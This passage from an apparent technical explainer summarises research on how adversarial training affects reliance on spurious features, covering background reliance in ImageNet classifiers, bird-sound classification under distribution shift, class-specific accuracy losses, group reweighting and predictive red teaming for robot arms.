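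Because 96% of the training data is in the majority group, a weight close to 0.5 gives the highest accuracy. Standard training therefore favors the spurious feature, which raises overall accuracy by 11 points but makes the classifier do worse than random guessing on the minority group.

The error covers a wide region. A typical minority input with the label "yes" has a core feature of 1 and a spurious feature of −2. The classifier's score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 × (−2) = −1, so it answers "no". The nearest point where it answers "yes" is 0.71 away, and the corresponding majority input is 4 away. A ball of radius 0.1 around that majority input is far from the region where the classifier fails. The few minority examples also have balls around them, but these examples carry only 4% of the weight in the objective.

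### Why an attack can make a spurious feature more attractive

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed that adversarial training on small balls can increase a network's reliance on spurious features. They started with linear regression, where a perturbation of size ε can add at most ε‖θ‖ to the size of the prediction error of a model with weights θ. For an ℓ₂ ball, ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for an ℓ∞ ball it is the sum of their absolute values.

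Suppose two features both equal the correct answer in the training data, but only the first will keep doing so. A predictor can put a weight of 1 on the first, or 0.5 on each. An ℓ₂ attack of size ε can add up to ε to the error if the predictor uses only the first feature, but only 0.71ε if it uses both, because the attacker has to split a limited perturbation between them. Adversarial training against ℓ₂ attacks therefore favours using both. An ℓ∞ attack can add up to ε in either case, because the attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so using the second feature has no advantage.

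The ℓ∞ result changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a model can predict the answer from it alone with a weight of one third, so the attack adds only ε/3. The background of a photograph might work like this, since it fills much of the picture and small pixel changes do not easily turn a lake into a forest.

To test this on real networks, Moayeri and colleagues used 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, covering two network sizes, two shapes of ball and five radii for each. In one test, they moved objects onto backgrounds taken either from another image of the same class or from a random image. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of background measures how much a network relies on the background.

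This difference was larger than after standard training for nine of the ten ℓ₂ networks, but for only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks, no more than expected by chance. For a ResNet50 trained at ℓ₂ radius 5, random backgrounds cut accuracy by a relative 18.9%, compared with 9.7% after standard training. On Waterbirds, the gap between the majority and the minority was larger for all ten ℓ₂ networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The researchers retrained only the last layer for Waterbirds, so these gaps reflect features the networks had learned from ImageNet.

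The kind of change in the test images mattered too. Noise and blur affect objects and backgrounds alike. On noisy or blurred images, the adversarially trained networks lost about the same share of their accuracy as the standard ones. They lost a larger share than the standard networks on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in unusual places and positions. Generally lower accuracy therefore cannot explain the ObjectNet result.

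Moayeri and colleagues also tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green according to class. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the networks withstood attacks on test images tinted the same way. Adversarial training therefore encourages networks to rely on spurious features that are hard to perturb, because these features improve robust accuracy on data like the training data. This reliance does harm only when the features stop correlating with the class.

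### When pixel-wise perturbations help

Wang and colleagues found conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations have the opposite effect. They trained a classifier on clean data, moved every training example in the direction that most worsened its predictions, and trained a second on the moved examples. They then compared the two classifiers on groups of equal size.

A rough calculation explains most of their results. Averaged over both groups, the spurious feature points towards the correct label by its central value times (2ζ − 1), where ζ is the majority's share of the data. The attack subtracts the same ε from this average and from the core feature's central value, so the feature with the smaller value loses the larger fraction. With ε = 0.1:

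| Core value | Spurious value | Majority share | Spurious average | Core loses | Spurious loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 96% | 1.84 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 60% | 0.40 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 96% | 0.92 | 5% | 11% |

In the first row, the core feature loses more of its strength, so training shifts towards the spurious one. Training should shift towards the core feature in the second row, because the correlation is too weak to hold up well under the attack, and in the third, because the core feature is easier to read. Wang and colleagues also found that ℓ∞ perturbations could help when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was more separable. They found that the perturbations did harm when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable, as in the example with 98% and 24%.

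The formulas describe a single round of perturbation, but adversarial training with a new attack at every step gave the same pattern. All the data were synthetic, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable the features of real photographs are. We therefore can't use the theory to predict whether training on small balls will help or harm for a given set of photographs. The theory does fit the finding that ℓ₂ training fairly consistently made ImageNet networks rely more on backgrounds, while ℓ∞ training did so only about half the time.

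### Birdsong from fixed recorders

The clearest improvement far from the training data comes from sound recordings. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify spectrograms, which are images of how strong each pitch is over time. They trained the networks on recordings that mostly contain one clearly audible bird and tested them on recordings from fixed outdoor microphones, with different equipment, background noise and several species calling at once.

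The researchers measured performance by mean average precision, which is 1 if a network ranks every recording that contains a species above every recording that does not. Over seven test collections, adversarial training raised the average from 0.38 to 0.41 for one type of network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another. The largest gain was on a collection with heavy noise and many overlapping calls, where the second network's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Its score stayed at 0.68 on the collection with the highest initial scores.

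Gains tended to be larger where the test recordings differed more from the training recordings. The rank correlation between the two was 0.43 for the training method that worked best and 0.75 for a variant that attacked the network's internal features. With only seven collections, even 0.75 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The improvement cannot come from removing the errors inside the balls. Heinrich and colleagues trained with single FGSM steps of size 0.1, and a ten-step attack of half that size still reduced every network's performance to almost nothing. Adversarial training seems to have regularized the networks, much as other perturbations of the training data do. The training also included adversarial weight perturbation and random changes to the weights, so part of the gain may be unrelated to the balls.

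The bird recordings differ in several ways from the cases where adversarial training did harm. A bird's call still identifies its species when the microphone and the weather change, and much of what changes is noise unrelated to any particular species. In the background tests, the misleading feature was large, hard to perturb and closely tied to the label. Before adversarial training, the bird networks scored poorly on the new recordings, whereas the driving networks almost never crashed on familiar roads. Heinrich and colleagues also chose the radius that worked best on a separate collection of outdoor recordings. At large radii, the driving networks could no longer drive even on familiar roads.

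None of these differences fully explains the driving result. A change of season is more like a change of microphone than a broken correlation, but adversarial weight perturbation did not fix the driving networks' errors. To find out whether the networks had relied on something seasonal, such as the colour of the verge, someone would have to change only that feature in the images and measure the steering.

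### Losses that fall on particular classes

Even when conditions don't change, most of the accuracy lost to adversarial training can come from a few classes. Wang and colleagues cite studies by Xu and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues as evidence that adversarial training can make classifiers less fair. In extreme cases from the robot experiments, the gesture networks that apparently classified every image as "idle" recognized neither command, and the strictest laser controller seems to have lost all three forward commands.

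Frank's condition for the ideal robust boundary shows how a milder version can arise. Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves, class A with centre −2 and standard deviation 1, and class B with centre 2 and standard deviation 2. The best single boundary is at −0.34 without an attack, and at 0.24 if an attack can move an input by 1.

| | Error rate, class A | Error rate, class B | Average |
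|---|---|---|---|
| Standard boundary | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Robust boundary | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |

The average error on clean inputs rises by only 1.6 points, but accuracy falls by nearly 7 points on class B, which was already the harder class, and rises on class A. The boundary moves toward class B, which protects class A. This happens because class A is densely packed, so an attack near its edge affects many inputs, while class B is spread out and has fewer inputs to lose at any one place. A developer who looks only at average clean accuracy would miss the loss on class B, just as they would miss a loss on a minority group.

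### Finding a failing group and repairing it

Methods designed for such errors change which inputs count in training. If the groups are known, one option is to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average loss in g ].

This resembles adversarial training, but the maximum runs over groups of real examples, with their own labels, instead of over points in a ball.

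Reweighting is simpler. Of 10,000 training examples in the two-feature model, 9,600 belong to the majority and 400 to the minority. If each minority example counts 24 times, the groups have equal weight, the spurious feature carries no information about the label, and the best classifier ignores it. Minority accuracy rises from 24% to 84%, and majority accuracy falls from 98% to 84%. On data with the original proportions, overall accuracy drops from 95% to 84%, so reweighting makes sense only if the minority matters more than its size suggests or will be more common in use than in training.

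The whole network may not need retraining. Moayeri and colleagues cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that standard training still learns the core features even when the network relies more on spurious ones. A little further training on data without the spurious features can then reduce that reliance. Moayeri and colleagues also note that, in broad comparisons, methods for handling changed conditions have improved little on standard training, and often only for certain kinds of change.

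For robots, another option is to use perturbations aimed at a suspected shortcut. *PerturBot* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 42% to 66% with two of its three kinds of perturbation. Each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points.

All of this requires knowing where the network fails, which can be hard to guess. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations to pick up and place objects, and succeeded about 65% of the time. A person standing unusually close to the table made almost no difference, but changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the success rate to about 10%.

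Their method looks for such conditions without running the robot:

1. Someone lists possible changes, such as a different table height, new lighting or an extra object.
2. An image generator edits ordinary camera images to show each change, and a second model discards poor edits.
3. A program measures how far each edited image lies from ordinary ones, using the robot network's own internal features instead of pixels.
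4. The share of edited images beyond a threshold serves as the predicted failure rate.

The program sets the threshold using the robot's normal failure rate. If the robot normally fails 35% of the time, the program sets the threshold so that 35% of ordinary images lie beyond it. If 90% of the images with a changed table height lie beyond that threshold, the program predicts a 10% success rate. In more than 500 trials on real robots, covering twelve conditions, the predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one network and 19 for another.

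Majumdar and colleagues then collected new demonstrations in the three conditions with the worst predictions and continued training on the old and new data together. Success rates rose to between two and seven times their previous level in those conditions, and to between two and five times in other conditions for which they had collected no new data. A large multiple can still leave a modest success rate if the starting rate was low, since seven times 10% is only 70%. But the new demonstrations supplied correct labels from the region where the robot was failing, which no ball around an old example could have done. The search can find only conditions that someone thinks to list.
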